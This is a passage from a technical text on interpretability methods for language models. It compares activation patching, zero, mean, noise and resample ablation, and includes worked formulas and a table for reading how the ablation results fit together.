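All of this would be consistent with a head that signals addition to the rest of the model. To test that, Quirke inserted the head's output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, but the rise was larger, 1.338, when the inserted output came from a question with the same operation as the target. The head's output carried something general about its prompt, but inserting it did not transfer the operation.

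Quirke found the same result in eight heads or groups of heads across three models. Restoring their outputs repaired most of the damage at the prompt's tokens, but none of them transferred the operation to another question under these controls. The result is limited because only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type received the full test. A control experiment also showed that the method could move a known task signal only when the target prompt left the task open. A portable instruction to add may exist in some other component. The experiments do show that a head can be necessary, readable and able to repair the damage without showing any sign of the computation one would naturally attribute to it.

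Specificity is a weaker requirement, but heads with a large effect can fail to meet it too. Huang selected five heads in a copying task, four of them in the first two layers, and they also mattered on held-out prompts. On those prompts, however, their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.139 nats, which was within the range for random sets of heads. Early heads may well supply something that many tasks require.

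Patching and ablation also measure different quantities. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, explains this with a component that writes a signal of strength $\alpha$, which the rest of the model multiplies by $\beta$. Copying the signal from prompt A into prompt B changes the final score by $\beta(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$. Zeroing it in prompt B changes the score by $-\beta\alpha_B$. With $\beta = 1$:

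| Signal in A | Signal in B | Change from patching | Change from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first row, the component writes the same value for both prompts, so patching it has no effect, but zeroing it does a lot of damage. The second row shows the opposite, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

When components are redundant, patching one can also flip the answer even though the model may work without it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), the companion to Khemais's paper, considers several components that each carry enough of a difference between two prompts that patching any one of them flips the answer.

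Khemais compared the two operations on five Mary-and-John sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using small groups of components that patching had identified. The effects differed in every case, by 0.224 to 0.852 on a scale where full recovery by patching is 1. The formula gives no predicted value for groups in a nonlinear model, so these results confirm a gap but don't test its size.

The formula extends to the other replacements. If the signal's average over many texts is $\bar\alpha$, mean ablation changes the score by $\beta(\bar\alpha - \alpha_B)$. Matched noise causes the same change on average, plus a random part with standard deviation $|\beta|\sigma$. Resampling is patching from a random prompt, so its average change is also the same. In this linear case, all three measure how far the component's output on the current text is from its average, so a component that always writes the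 same value shows no effect under any of them, even if that value is necessary.

To find out what an output contained, the experimenter has to vary one thing at a time. Computing the noise's moments from texts that share a subject or a relation, as suggested for the factual prompts, removes everything except what those texts have in common. Even then, a drop in damage shows only that preserving the shared part helps. Finding out whether later layers would use that part in the same way in another prompt requires a transfer test with Quirke's controls. Finding where a model needs information also doesn't show where to change it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites earlier work in which the layers that causal tracing linked to a fact did not predict which layers were best for editing it.

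### Reading mean, noise and resample ablation together

Running all three replacements (noise, resampling and the mean) on the same texts rules out more explanations than running any one alone. The table applies to noise with the full covariance and moments computed from a dataset. An effect is "large" if it is clearly greater than the effect of ablating comparable random components, or of adding noise where no comparable component exists. If later layers respond linearly, noise and resampling should each do about twice as much damage as the mean, so a ratio of two is no reason to treat their results as different from the mean's.

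| Mean | Noise | Resampling | What the pattern allows | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Small | The model can do without this output on these texts, at least while the rest is intact. A backup, a cancelling component or a rarely needed signal remains possible. | Ablate it together with other layers, and look at the loss token by token |
| Large | Large | Large | The model probably needs something in the output that varies between texts. Its content remains unknown. | Train a constant to see how much of the damage remains |
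| Small | Large | Large | The model can manage without the output but not with a false or random value there. The layer may share its information with another. | Add noise to the real output, and ablate the likely partner as well |
| Small | Large | Small | Something particular to the noise does the harm, such as badly estimated moments or values that real outputs never take. | Check the first token, the covariance and the largest coordinates |
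| Small | Small | Large | Later layers respond to a feature of real outputs that the Gaussian lacks, and another text's version of it misleads them. | Resample from texts that share a subject or a relation |
| Large | Small | Small | The average itself is probably a bad input, for example because it lies between two groups of real outputs or leaves the stream too short. | Try zeros and a trained constant |
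| Large | Large | Small | Later layers may need a realistic output but not the one for this text. The other texts may also share the information that matters. | Resample from more varied texts |
| Large | Small | Large | The noise may still carry information about the text, as it does when its moments come from the current output. | Recompute the moments from other texts |
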